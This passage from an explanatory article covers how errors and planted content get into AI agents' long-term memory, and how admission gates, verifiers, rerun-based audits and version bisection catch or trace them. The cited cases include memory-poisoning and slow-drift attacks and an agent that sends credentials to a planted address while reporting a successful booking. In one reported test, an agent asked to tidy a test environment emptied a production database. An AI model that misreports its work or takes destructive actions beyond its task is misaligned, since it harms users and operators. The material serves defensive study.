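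ChatGPT users can also keep a memory from forming by using a temporary chat, which never creates or updates memories. Before the chat starts, they can choose whether it may read existing memories. Blocking access is roughly equivalent to hiding everything in Memory Sandbox. If a strange answer goes away when the user asks the same question in a temporary chat without personalisation, memory is a likely cause. Project-only memory limits the spread of an error because chats inside the project and chats outside it can't refer to each other.

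### How often users ask for memories, and how often they correct them

The best evidence on what users do comes from two studies in which people donated their ChatGPT histories to researchers. For every memory ChatGPT had saved, the researchers examined the message the user sent just before.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Where the users lived | Mostly the United States and Europe | India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
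| Users with stored memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Average per user with memories | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Memories the user had asked for | 4.1% | 4.64% |

(The averages are calculated from the other figures.) The two groups of users differ a great deal, but the shares are almost the same. Dash and colleagues also found that 25 of the 65 participants had asked for a memory at least once.

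Both teams detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Zaman and Hoque added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, but the search could still miss a request in Hausa, or one phrased as "from now on, answer in French". The true share of requested memories is therefore probably somewhat higher. Users may also want some memories they didn't request. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they are vegetarian may well expect it to remember. Zaman and Hoque conclude that the system bypasses users' choice, but their counts show only that most users haven't chosen their entries one by one, so they may not know what the list contains.

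ChatGPT doesn't reliably notify users when it saves something, either. When Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves, the "memory updated" notice sometimes didn't appear. The data in both analyses also predate June 2026, when ChatGPT began creating more of its memory through a background process that runs without a user's request.

There is little good data on how often people open their memory page and correct what they find. The donated files can't fill this gap because the researchers searched conversations, where corrections made on the settings page don't appear. The 4% already includes corrections made in conversation with the word "forget", so those are rare. It's also unclear how many people turn memory off. Zaman and Hoque suggest that some of the 291 users without any entries had done so, but others may have said nothing that ChatGPT would save.

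The best indication that most users don't maintain their memory lists comes from OpenAI, though it gave no figures. When it introduced its new memory system, it said that the old one "relied on users to manually manage updates", as quoted by the technology site Thurrott, and that the list often went stale and could contain contradictory memories. This would have been a much smaller problem if most users had been updating their lists. OpenAI had a reason to stress the old system's faults because it was promoting a replacement, but it also has the usage data.

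Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), who made their own support chatbots, disagreed in interviews about forgetting. Several wanted to remove conversations, one wanted to preserve everything, and another wanted to block a memory for a while and reactivate it later, which is similar to the hiding feature in Memory Sandbox. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, two participants talked about inspecting, changing or deleting stored memories, and one reported that memory went wrong every three or four days. The researchers caution that their interviews don't show how common these experiences are. People who are attached to a companion character have far more reason to look after its memory than someone who uses an assistant for recipes.

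### How many wrong entries a user would find

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's words. That figure is actually the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's context, which includes earlier memories, so an entry that repeats a mistake from an older one would score well.

In a second test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported and 4% unsupported. The last two groups make up about three of the 31 entries on an average user's list. Some of these are probably correct, because ChatGPT took them from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. The ratings also don't cover entries that were accurate but have since gone out of date, such as the cough.

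Reading 31 entries takes about five minutes at ten seconds each, so the average user in this sample is more likely to leave the list unread because nothing prompts them to open it than because it is too long. Reading it once isn't enough, because an entry can go out of date a week later.

The new summary is quicker to read, but OpenAI says it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and a user can't correct those details in the summary. OpenAI's stated goals for memory are to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current. Its tests follow those goals, which don't include letting a user find and remove a false memory. Background updating does some of the user's work, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But it is also consolidation, the step that caused the damage in Zhang and colleagues'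 puzzle experiments, though OpenAI's system is different and nobody has tested it in that way.

### What users can't judge or repair

Users can judge what an agent remembers about their address and tastes better than they can judge its working procedures. In the puzzle experiments, the faulty lessons had lost the conditions under which they held, yet read as plausibly as sound ones. A user would notice that the answers had got worse but not know which lesson to remove. Skilled users are a partial exception. A programmer who knows a project may well spot a wrong build command in Claude Code's notes about it.

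The refund rule is a harder case. It concerns the shop rather than any one customer, so it wouldn't appear on a page that showed customers what the agent remembered about them. If it did appear, customers would have no reason to report it, because it favours them. The error came from a customer in the first place, and a customer on day 50 would benefit from adding it.

Giving users more control over memory therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and an operator has to decide which source to trust for each kind of information. It makes sense to let customers correct their preferences and circumstances directly, because they know these best and rarely gain by misstating them. The order record is more reliable for a purchase date, since a refund may depend on it. Staff should control rules and procedures, because they can review a change before the agent stores it.

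The other limit is that editing a memory doesn't change the memories derived from it. Deleting the shop's refund rule by hand would leave its twelve derived memories, and a supervisor could easily overlook the vaguer ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same danger for personal profiles, where a claim may remain active after someone has removed the conversation that supported it. They regard it as an open question how reliably personal memory systems propagate deletions. A button that acts on one entry can't solve this alone, but it could send the entry to a procedure like MemoRepair's, so that the user decides what to delete and the software finds the memories derived from it.

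### Showing sources at the moment of use

Supporters of user editing can answer the objection that people don't read memory lists by showing memories alongside the answers that use them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT began to show a Sources icon under personalised answers in May 2026. Tapping it opens the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions used in the answer, and for some subscribers files and emails too. The user can correct or delete a memory there, or mark it as not relevant.

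This improves on a settings page because an odd answer gives the user a reason to look, and there are only a few items to check. It also helps with memories that are true but out of place. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* described a companion that interrupted a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. The stored entry was accurate, so reading a list of memories would not have revealed the problem.

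The feature has gaps, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. Sources may not show every factor that shaped an answer, and anyone who receives the answer through a shared link can't see Sources. OpenAI describes Sources as showing what went into an answer, which is different from what went into a memory. If an answer relied on a wrong summary, the user might see the summary but not the conversation behind it. Linking each memory to the message that triggered it would only partly help. In the data of Dash and colleagues, that message contained on average 47% of the memory's words, and adding the rest of the conversation raised the share only to 63%.

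Dash and colleagues propose stepping in earlier, with a tool called Attribution Shield. It warns users when a question would reveal something sensitive about them and suggests a neutral version, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" in place of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis". They report that over 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the information to the user. Their best model scored 0.59 on similarity to the original question, where 1 would mean the same content, so some rewrites may not get the user a useful answer. The tool is meant to protect privacy, but it would also prevent errors like the Nirvana entry, in which ChatGPT treated a request as a statement about the person making it.

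Showing a memory's source helps only if the person who sees it knows enough to spot an error and has a reason to object. A customer who reads "60 days" and gets a refund won't tap the icon. If the shop had required staff to approve each refund, and the agent had shown its source with each request, someone who knew the limit was 30 days would have seen "a customer's statement, 3 March" beside the first of the 40.

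## Checking changes before they are stored

Snapshots, lineage graphs, selective repair and user corrections all deal with a wrong memory after it is already in use. Chris Latimer, the chief executive of Vectorize, argued in a September 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, that this is too late and that the effort belongs at the moment of writing. After an incident, he said, people mostly regret "what you wish you didn't let into the memory system in the first place". He compared a planted memory to a phishing email, where it helps to know who clicked the link but is much better to stop the email before it reaches an inbox.

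Vectorize sells a memory product, and Latimer was talking about attackers, but his argument also applies to honest mistakes. The shop could have prevented all its losses by refusing one write on 3 March. By 2 June the same error had led to twelve more memories and 40 refunds. Repair takes more work each week an error survives, whereas the work of checking a write is fixed. Checking matters even more for secrets, because deleting a key later doesn't help if someone has already copied it. Latimer found passwords and access keys in plain text in the memory of his own coding agents.

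*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a filter applied when the agent reads can choose only among the entries that the search returned, so it can't recover the right entry if wrong ones crowd it out. With noise at a ratio of 8:1, a filter applied when the agent writes to memory kept accuracy at 96.6% on a pharmacology collection and 93.6% on recent research papers, compared with 32% and 45.2% for a memory that stored everything. The filter needed only the identity of the source and the novelty of the content.

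### Rules and detectors

An admission gate is a program that decides which proposed memories enter the store. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines two measures for judging one:

contamination rate = wrong memories in the store / all memories in the store

admission recall = correct memories admitted / correct memories proposed

A gate should be measured by both recall and contamination rate, because a gate that refuses everything never lets in an error. The shop had no gate, so it stored all 888 sound memories, a recall of 100%, and 13 of the 901 new memories were wrong, a contamination rate of 1.4%. That rate looks harmless because it counts a wrong refund rule the same as a wrong note about a customer's favourite colour.

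The best-known open-source gate is Agent Memory Guard, from the software security organisation OWASP. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it screens every read and write. Its detectors look for phrases typical of prompt injection (text that tries to give the agent new instructions), leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also stores hashes of entries that should never change. For each finding, a policy file determines whether the guard allows the write, redacts part of it, quarantines it for later inspection or blocks it.

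The project tested the guard on 55 cases, 40 attacks and 15 harmless ones. The guard caught 37 of the attacks (92.5% recall) and raised no false alarms. A typical check took 59 microseconds, fast enough to run on every write. Two of the missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the detector's fixed pattern allowed. The third was a block of 58,913 bytes, just under the size limit.

Fifteen harmless cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A guard that wrongly stopped 18% of harmless writes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of letting all fifteen through. The project's team also chose the attacks by hand, and its leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current rules "a first layer". She acknowledges that an attacker can read the published rules and disguise a secret by encoding it.

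The test's main limitation for slow errors is that each case ran on a fresh guard with no history. In production, a second check for entries that suddenly grow tenfold would have caught the oversized block, but a fresh guard has no earlier size to compare with. The test also included no series of writes that each looked normal, with an error visible only across the whole series.

### Errors that look plausible

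The guard would have let the refund rule through, because "Refunds within 60 days" is short, contains no secret and gives no suspicious instruction. Protected entries wouldn't have helped either, because the shop had stored nothing about refunds. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) makes the point that memory can fill with errors even without an attacker, so a defence designed against attackers doesn't limit those errors.

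Some systems use a language model to check whether the evidence supports a proposed memory before storing it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested how well this works on 391 real memory writes. The preceding conversations supported 313 of these memories but not the other 78. In one unsupported case, a user hoped to found a sports academy and had supportive friends, but the stored memory said she was already building the academy with their support.

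Three models acted as verifiers. Each cell gives the share of memories they admitted under three conditions, in order. They first saw only the passages cited for the memory, then saw more of the earlier conversation, and then also had to check each part of the claim.

| Verifier | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% / 80.8% / 76.9% | 90.4% / 90.1% / 90.7% |
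| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% / 76.9% / 59.0% | 83.7% / 97.1% / 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% / 89.7% / 88.5% | 94.6% / 97.4% / 97.4% |

Even the strictest combination admitted 46 of the 78 unsupported memories. Showing the verifier more of the conversation mostly helped it keep sound memories, because the cited passages were often incomplete. It didn't reliably help the verifier reject bad ones, and it made Gemma and Llama worse at rejecting them. In a separate set of constructed cases, where each memory wrongly connected facts from different conversations, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the errors, or 11.4% when it checked each part. When Liu and Zhao replaced the related facts with irrelevant passages, the share of bad memories that got through fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, so errors were harder to catch when true, related facts surrounded them.

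These verifiers are mid-sized open models, and stronger models may do better. Models produced most of the reference labels, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

The refund rule was a similar overstatement. The customer's message supported only the claim that a customer reported a colleague's promise of 60 days, but the agent stored it as the shop's policy. A careful verifier could have objected to this, but one that looked only for supporting text would not have. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found this weakness in a published consistency check called A-MemGuard. With four families of language model, the check rejected 0%, 1%, 18% and 0% of false memories, because the false memories came with source text that supported them. With one family, it also withheld about a third of the true memories.

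*MemPoison* (2026) points out that, when a memory is written, even a perfect verifier could check it only against its source and the memories already stored, not against later entries that the agent will combine with it. For example, "This shop is relaxed about late returns" may accurately describe one conversation and cause trouble only when the agent uses it to decide a refund.

### Approval by a person

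A human reviewer can catch what these verifiers miss, because the reviewer knows facts that aren't in the conversation, such as the shop's real refund limit.

The open-source tool agent-memory adapts code review to the memory of coding agents. The agent proposes a change, and a person sees it as a memory diff and applies or rejects it. To keep the work manageable, the tool applies working notes and known pitfalls immediately and holds only lasting entries, such as conventions and decisions, for review. As a result, a wrong rule that enters as a working note gets no review.

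At about ten writes a day, the shop's supervisor could review everything in under two minutes. A much larger company would need to choose what to send to reviewers, and *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, 2026) shows that much may still need review. Its system, GovMem, decides whether a lesson drawn from an agent's past runs should be stored in memory. It accounts for runs that depend on the same source, so one mistake repeated five times doesn't count as five confirmations. On 120 candidates labelled by people, GovMem cut the rate of wrong promotions from 37.1% to 3.2%, though the rate was 11.1% on the held-out portion. Its review burden was 69.2%, and it directly stored only 44.8% of the lessons worth keeping. Qi presents GovMem as a way to study the problem, not as an efficient automatic writer.

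Such a queue is useful only if people read it. In the shop, 68 of every 69 proposed memories would be sound, so a supervisor who approved everything without looking would almost always be right. I expect attention would fade, but direct measurements for agent memory are hard to find. The closest evidence is a preliminary study for *MemoSync* (2026), a tool that helps developers manage an agent's memory across projects. When participants switched projects, they typically copied their context documents with little revision and assumed that the agent would interpret them correctly, and as a result it often behaved unexpectedly. Those developers were reusing their own documents, and someone checking an agent's proposal might be either more or less careful.

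### What checks cost when nothing is wrong

Most writes are harmless, so the everyday effect of a check before storage depends on how it handles them. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested two filters on five long LoCoMo conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 3 of 750, the same three in each of three runs, and increased token use by 1.5%. A second filter, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, dropped only 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 of these drops found that only two were justified.

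The filter at reading misfired more often than the filter at writing, but it changed accuracy by only +0.6 points, well within the margin of error, because most of the memories it dropped weren't needed for the answer. Bhowmik suggests that it misfired more often because it saw a short extracted sentence without the original message or the user's question, whereas the filter at writing saw the whole message. The two filters also had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. It does suggest that checking memories at writing, while the source is still available, may have an advantage.

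Ordinary chat is an easy test for detectors, because few people discuss passwords or system instructions with a friend. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) used harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. Two detectors based on language models flagged 42.8% of them, while a set of fixed rules flagged 1.5%. An agent that manages a company's security settings would constantly need to store such sentences, and with the language-model detectors it would lose about two in five of them.

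More thorough checking can also make a verifier refuse sound memories. Liu and Zhao gave their verifiers four extra true details to confirm and left the memory unchanged. Gemma's admission rate for sound memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. Refusals matter because a missing memory can do as much harm as a wrong one. On questions that needed a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points. In a similar test, distorting the memory raised the rate by 84 to 93 points.

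### Expiry dates, warnings and storing less

An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can last. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, describes a gate that refuses to show the agent any entry that is past its period of validity, replaced by a newer entry or awaiting review. It ranks the remaining entries by a score that includes a penalty for age,

penalty = λ × log(1 + age)

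where λ sets how much age counts. The logarithm makes the penalty grow more slowly as a memory gets older. If age is in days, a memory from 90 days ago has less than twice the penalty of one from ten days ago, so this penalty alone would do little against an old error.

A fixed expiry date would do more. If the shop's refund rule had expired after 30 days, the agent would have stopped reading it on 2 April, after about 13 of the 40 refunds if they were evenly spread. Memories derived from the rule would have stayed unless they had the same expiry date. Sound memories would also expire, as they do under the AWS retention limit, so someone would have to renew them. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a practitioner's account, recommends a forgetting policy for every file that an agent always loads. Its evidence is counts from the writer's own system, with no controlled test.

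Another approach is to keep the entry but warn the agent about it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* cites a test of such a warning, which told the agent that a different agent had written the stored text. One kind of contamination then occurred in 33.3% of cases, down from 88.8%. The article calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary" because a third of the cases still failed.

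The figures come from Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev, whose *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* is the abstract of a talk scheduled for late October 2026. Argha says that the server itself adds the warning and tells the agent the context may be stale. The full design also includes a risk rating for each write, a note of who wrote an entry and when, and a hash of the related files, which reveals whether they have changed since. The abstract describes the testing only as controlled and doesn't give the model, task or number of trials, so the result shows at most that a warning can help.

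Storing less reduces the work for every other method. *Agent memory*, an overview on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, recommends keeping stable preferences, approved conventions and verified facts, and being wary of speculation, passing errors and untrusted content. Choosing Python for one prototype, for example, doesn't establish a lasting preference. But nobody knows in advance which details will matter, as with the peanut allergy that a summary reduced to "dietary preferences". A shop can partly avoid this tradeoff by archiving raw conversations and letting the agent read only a small set of approved entries.

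### Memories that become wrong after the check

Latimer's comparison fails in one important respect, because a phishing email is harmful when it arrives, whereas a memory can be correct when the agent stores it and wrong a month later. *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Backslash asked Claude Sonnet 5 to tidy up a test environment. In ten of twelve runs, the agent instead ran a cleanup script that emptied the production database. Nobody had attacked the agent. It had acted on a fact that was no longer true. Any accurate check would admit such a fact when it is first stored, because it is still true then.

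Later evidence doesn't reliably lead models to correct a stored memory. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview describes STALE, a set of 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% overall accuracy.

The agent's own rewriting can also introduce errors into a memory that passed its first check. Liu and Zhao measured how often the certainty of an event changed during repeated consolidation, for example from planned to completed. With Gemma the rate rose from 15.8% when the agent first extracted the memories to 78.1% by the fourth round, and with Qwen from 12.0% to 92.6%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so consolidation may not account for the whole rise. A gate would have to check every rewrite, but the verifiers in the same paper were poor at spotting this kind of change.

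Prevention and recovery therefore complement each other, and people who favour prevention partly accept this. Latimer grants that knowing where a planted memory came from helps contain the damage. OWASP's guard records each decision and takes snapshots so an operator can roll the memory back. MemTX keeps new beliefs provisional until they pass its checks, and if one later proves wrong, it also withdraws the beliefs derived from it.

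A gate can also block a correction. The overview describes a fault that researchers found in their own live memory service, MemClaw. Its duplicate filter could reject a write that contradicted an existing memory before the service could replace the old entry. In the shop, the supervisor's "refunds within 30 days" on 2 June closely resembles the stored "refunds within 60 days", so a filter of this kind could discard the correction and keep the error.

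## Whether a slow error is found while it can still be traced

Some errors will pass any gate, so recovery depends on somebody noticing them later and tracing them to their source. People who trust recovery expect errors to show up in use and to be traceable through the records, while critics expect a slow error to look like normal behaviour until the records needed to explain it have expired.

### Why checks on single steps miss slow errors

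A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. They followed each agent's behaviour over time instead of checking only whether the attack succeeded, according to an article by the Regina researcher, reprinted by Stuff. One of their four kinds of attack, slow drift, could pass evaluations of individual steps and became apparent only when it affected later interactions. Some agents looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack took full effect, so a team that inspected them during a good stretch would have wrongly cleared them.

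The article gives no detection rates. The nearest evidence comes from agents without lasting memory that read a planted instruction during a single run. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari (2026) generated 12,536 synthetic runs and labelled every step as harmless, the point where the instruction entered, hijacked, or a failed attack. A simple statistical detector that used surface features and did not model the order of events caught 55.4% of the attacks. It caught only 23.1% of those with a delayed effect and 8.2% of those that partially hijacked the agent, and slow errors are both delayed and partial.

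Reading the whole record of a run seems to help a lot. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a small model that reads a complete log and labels every step. It found the exact entry points in 98.7% of attacked runs and raised false alarms on 2.9% of the harmless runs designed to look suspicious. The two results come from different papers, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much reading the whole log helps. Training such a model on slow errors would also be hard. Pinjari's runs have fewer than six steps on average, whereas the refund rule was in use for 91 days across many separate conversations. The shop also has no labelled examples of its own slow errors to train on.

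Detectors of this kind are also designed to catch attacks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested ordinary stored traits, such as a user's impatience or care with money, in 105 scenarios on seven frontier models. The traits silently affected the agents' tool calls in situations where the traits didn't apply. Such a memory can be accurate, so neither a fact check nor an attack detector would flag it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues point out in *Remembering More, Risking More* that safety tests typically examine one task at a time, while a deployed agent carries memory from earlier tasks into later, unrelated ones.

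The shop could have found its error more easily in its order system, which holds the date of every purchase and refund. Each refund conversation looked normal on its own, because the customer asked, the agent consulted its memory and the agent paid. The agent granted a wrong refund every two or three days, so a weekly list of refunds paid after day 30 would have exposed the problem within about a week. This check doesn't require access to the agent's memory, but it does require a written standard to compare against and outcomes that a program can read, and many of the things agents remember have neither.

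Without such a list, how soon the error is found depends on how much a person reads. Suppose the shop pays 100 refunds a week and three are wrong, or about 40 in thirteen weeks. A supervisor who reads five random refunds a week has a 14% chance of seeing a wrong one each week and would wait about seven weeks on average. If she reads twenty, the chance rises to 49% and the average wait falls to two weeks. These figures assume that she checks the purchase date and knows the limit.

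### Finding which memory caused a bad outcome

Once the supervisor has seen a wrong refund, she has to find the memory that caused it, and reading the memories the agent used may not be enough. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One harmless memory looks suspicious, while another that looks routine contains a false payment address. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. The two memories are hard to tell apart by wording or relevance, and only rerunning the task without the false address shows which one caused the harm.

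Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, built an auditing method on such reruns. It starts from a harmful event, consisting of a request, the bad answer and the memories the agent retrieved. The method removes one of those memories, runs the request again and calculates

influence(m) = h(original answer) − h(answer without memory m)

where h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A memory scores 1 if removing it makes the harm disappear.

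Suppose the agent refunded a customer on day 45 after reading four memories: the refund rule, the summary "This shop is relaxed about late returns", a note on delivery times and the customer's address. If removing the rule makes the agent refuse the refund, the rule scores 1. Removing the address changes nothing, so it scores 0. But the rule and the summary might each be enough to make the agent pay. In that case removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0 although together they caused the refund.

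Tan and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second score for memories that don't fit in with the rest. The method links each memory to others on similar subjects, and a small language model judges whether they contradict each other. A memory's oddity is the sum, over its neighbours, of how strongly they conflict multiplied by how similar they are. After putting both scores on a common scale, the method ranks the memories by

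suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × oddity

and removes those at the top. It scores all the harmful events against the same unchanged memory and deletes only at the end, so the order of the events doesn't affect the result.

The oddity score would help the shop little, because the refund rule contradicted nothing already in memory and the memories derived from it agree with it. The shop would have to rely on the influence score, and that is when overlapping memories cause the most trouble.

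Tan and colleagues tested the method against a published attack in two settings, multiple-choice questions and online shopping. They measured how often the attack still worked after cleaning, as the share of bad memories in the store rose. Each cell gives results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, in that order.

| Setting | Attack success before cleaning | 10% bad | 15% bad (shopping) or 20% (questions) | 24% bad (shopping) or 25% (questions) | 63% bad (shopping) or 50% (questions) |
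|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70% / 50% / 70% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% / 70% | 90% / 100% / 100% |
| Shopping | 83.3% / 80% / 80% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.7% / 80% / 86.7% | 100% / 96.7% / 100% |

The paper's main results give 10% for DeepSeek on questions with 20% bad memories, not 0%. The "before" column uses the same figure for every share of bad memories, so the higher numbers on the right don't mean that cleaning made matters worse.

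The method goes from almost complete success to almost complete failure between 15% and 25%. Tan and colleagues explain that beyond this point the bad memories support one another, so removing one leaves others that produce the same harm, and a large group that agrees no longer looks odd. They treat the memory store as broadly compromised at that stage and suggest that restoring an earlier version or cleaning all of it may be more appropriate.

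The row of zeros at lower shares depends on combining the two scores with the right weights. Either score alone left the attack working in 28% to 50% of cases. With both scores, the attack still worked in 24% to 36% of cases when influence had a weight of 0.4, and in 19% to 40% when it had a weight of 0.8. The paper compares these weights on the same tasks that supply its main results, so it gives little reason to think that a weight of 0.6 would suit another company's memory.

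The shop has 13 bad memories out of 1,401, or 0.9%. This is far below the danger point but probably understates the risk, because an agent reads only a few memories for each task. The relevant figure is the share of bad memories among those it retrieves for a refund question. If it retrieves four and three come from the rule, deleting any one of the three may not change its answer. On 4 March there was only one bad memory to find. Each memory the agent later derived from the rule made tracing by reruns less reliable, so waiting harms the customers or the shop and also makes the error harder to trace.

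To rerun the refund of day 45, the shop also needs either a record of which memories the agent read or a snapshot of the memory as it was that day, so that it can repeat the search and reconstruct them. Tan and colleagues say their method can't deal with failures that nobody detects.

In principle an agent could run the test before every action and catch bad memories early, but it would have to rerun everything that followed for each retrieved memory. Pan and colleagues instead run the comparisons in advance and record whether neutralising a memory changes the next action, stops an attack, prevents a rule violation or makes a failing task succeed. They train a smaller model to predict these effects, and it scores each memory in a single pass before the agent acts. This could help find bad memories sooner, but the model learns from attacks, and an honest error such as the refund rule may look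 different.

### Searching the versions for the first bad one

If the shop kept every version of its memory, it can find the bad write without knowing which memories are linked. Programmers find bad code changes this way, using a method called bisection, and git has a command for it. They take one version known to work and one known to fail, test the version halfway between, discard the half that can't contain the bad change, and repeat until one change is left.

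The shop's last good version is number 500, from the evening of 2 March, and the current version, 1,401, is bad, so the first bad version is one of 901 candidates. Testing a version means loading it into a copy of the agent and asking it to refund a purchase made 45 days ago. Testing the middle candidate each time roughly halves the number left, so ten tests are always enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

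| Test | Version tested | Result | First bad version lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Refund granted | 501–950 |
| 2 | 725 | Refund granted | 501–725 |
| 3 | 612 | Refund granted | 501–612 |
| 4 | 556 | Refund granted | 501–556 |
| 5 | 528 | Refund granted | 501–528 |
| 6 | 514 | Refund granted | 501–514 |
| 7 | 507 | Refund granted | 501–507 |
| 8 | 503 | Refund granted | 501–503 |
| 9 | 501 | Refund granted | 501 |

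Nine tests show that version 500 is good and version 501 is bad, so write 501 introduced the error. The supervisor can then open the write log and see that the agent added "refunds within 60 days" in that write.

The search needs a test that exposes the error, here a question about a purchase between day 31 and day 60, so the supervisor needs to understand the error fairly well before she starts. She also has to check that version 500 passes. With nothing stored about refunds, the model might guess a limit, and if it guesses 60 days, the good versions will fail the test too. Every test should use the same prompt, tools and model, so that only the memory differs.

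A language model may also give different answers to the same question. If each test is correct 90% of the time, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is only 35%, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the versions. Running the test five times at each version and taking the majority result raises that chance to 92%. This takes fifty runs instead of ten, which is still less work than reading 901 changes.

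A team that saves one snapshot a day can use the same method. Seven tests identify the day among 91, and a memory diff for that day then leaves about ten writes to read. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use snapshots similarly in a benchmark of 155 runs of up to 60 sessions each. They compare the memory before and after the session in which a bad instruction entered, and treat the entries that carry it as the originals. They count it as persistence when a later session retrieves an original, and as propagation when it retrieves an entry that a later write created or rewrote to carry the instruction.

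Bisection finds only the original write, 501. The supervisor still has to trace the twelve memories derived from it, and missing lineage links can hide some of them. Yang and colleagues have a language model judge whether an entry repeats the bad instruction exactly, in paraphrase or in part. That could catch a summary that kept only part of the meaning, though the shop would be relying on a model's judgement. Yang and colleagues also already know which session introduced the problem, because they put it there.

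### When drift has no first bad write

Bisection assumes that the memory is good up to some version and bad after it. This assumption can fail, as in the simulated attacks, where behaviour sometimes looked better for a while before getting worse. Suppose that during April the agent's search preferred entries about a spring sale, so it didn't retrieve the refund rule. Version 950 would then pass the test although it contains the rule. Bisection would discard versions 501 to 950 and end at whichever later write let the agent retrieve the rule again. The supervisor might undo that write, see the test pass, and leave the rule in place.

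Gradual errors are even harder to trace, because there may be no single write that caused them. Suppose the shop's memory began with the correct limit and a note that supervisors decide on exceptions. The agent then rewrote the entry eighty times, dropping a little of the wording each time, and the chance that it would grant a late refund rose from 5% to 85%, one point per rewrite. If the supervisor calls a version bad when it grants more than half of such refunds, bisection will identify the 46th rewrite, at 51%. Undoing that one change would only lower the chance to about 84%, because the other seventy-nine rewrites each contributed just as much.

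The puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest a better repair for gradual drift. Consolidating everything in one pass did no harm in those experiments, so a team can set aside the damaged summary and make a new one from the raw records. The team doesn't need to find the first bad write, but it must have kept the raw records.

Asking the agent a fixed set of questions with known answers every week would catch gradual drift earlier than complaints would. Twenty questions about refunds, deliveries and opening hours would show the share of right answers falling over a month, even if each week's change was small. But the questions cover only what somebody thought to ask. To catch an error in the refund limit, they would have to include a purchase between day 31 and day 60, and the shop would need to have thought carefully about the limit already to know that.

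### Whether the old versions still exist

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long wrong memories last in deployed agents before someone finds them. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Rob O'Connor, a security chief at the technology company Insight, says the effects of a planted memory may not become visible for weeks or months. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in the same article that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique. These are opinions about attacks, and attackers try to stay hidden. Microsoft (2026) observed companies trying to influence what several AI assistants remember and recommend, but its account doesn't establish how long any planted memory survived.

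Platforms that keep version histories could produce the missing figure by measuring the time between each wrong write and its correction. The average would be too low because it would leave out errors that nobody has found yet, and a platform that deletes old versions after 30 days couldn't tell when older errors began. But even a biased figure would help a company decide how long to keep its records.

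Until such data exists, the only comparison available is between the shop's invented 91 days and the retention periods that platforms set. Google Cloud's default of a year covers that period, but Anthropic's 30 days do not. Short retention does the most harm to the investigation of gradual errors, for which the early versions matter most. An entry that went wrong over eighty rewrites loses its oldest versions first, and bisection may then find that every surviving version fails. By contrast, the agent wrote the refund rule once and never edited it, so the version that introduced the error is also the current one, and its date survives.

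A company can choose how often to test for errors, though not when one will surface on its own. If it asks its fixed questions every two weeks, any error they can expose will be at most about two weeks old when someone sees it, so a 30-day history is long enough. If it audits only quarterly, the record of how many of the errors began will have expired by the time they are found. Exporting one snapshot a month to separate storage also helps, because twelve extra copies a year cost little to store and give any later search a good version to start from.

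### Laws that require logs and laws that require erasure

How long an operator keeps its records isn't entirely its own choice. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. Three articles set out the duty:

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
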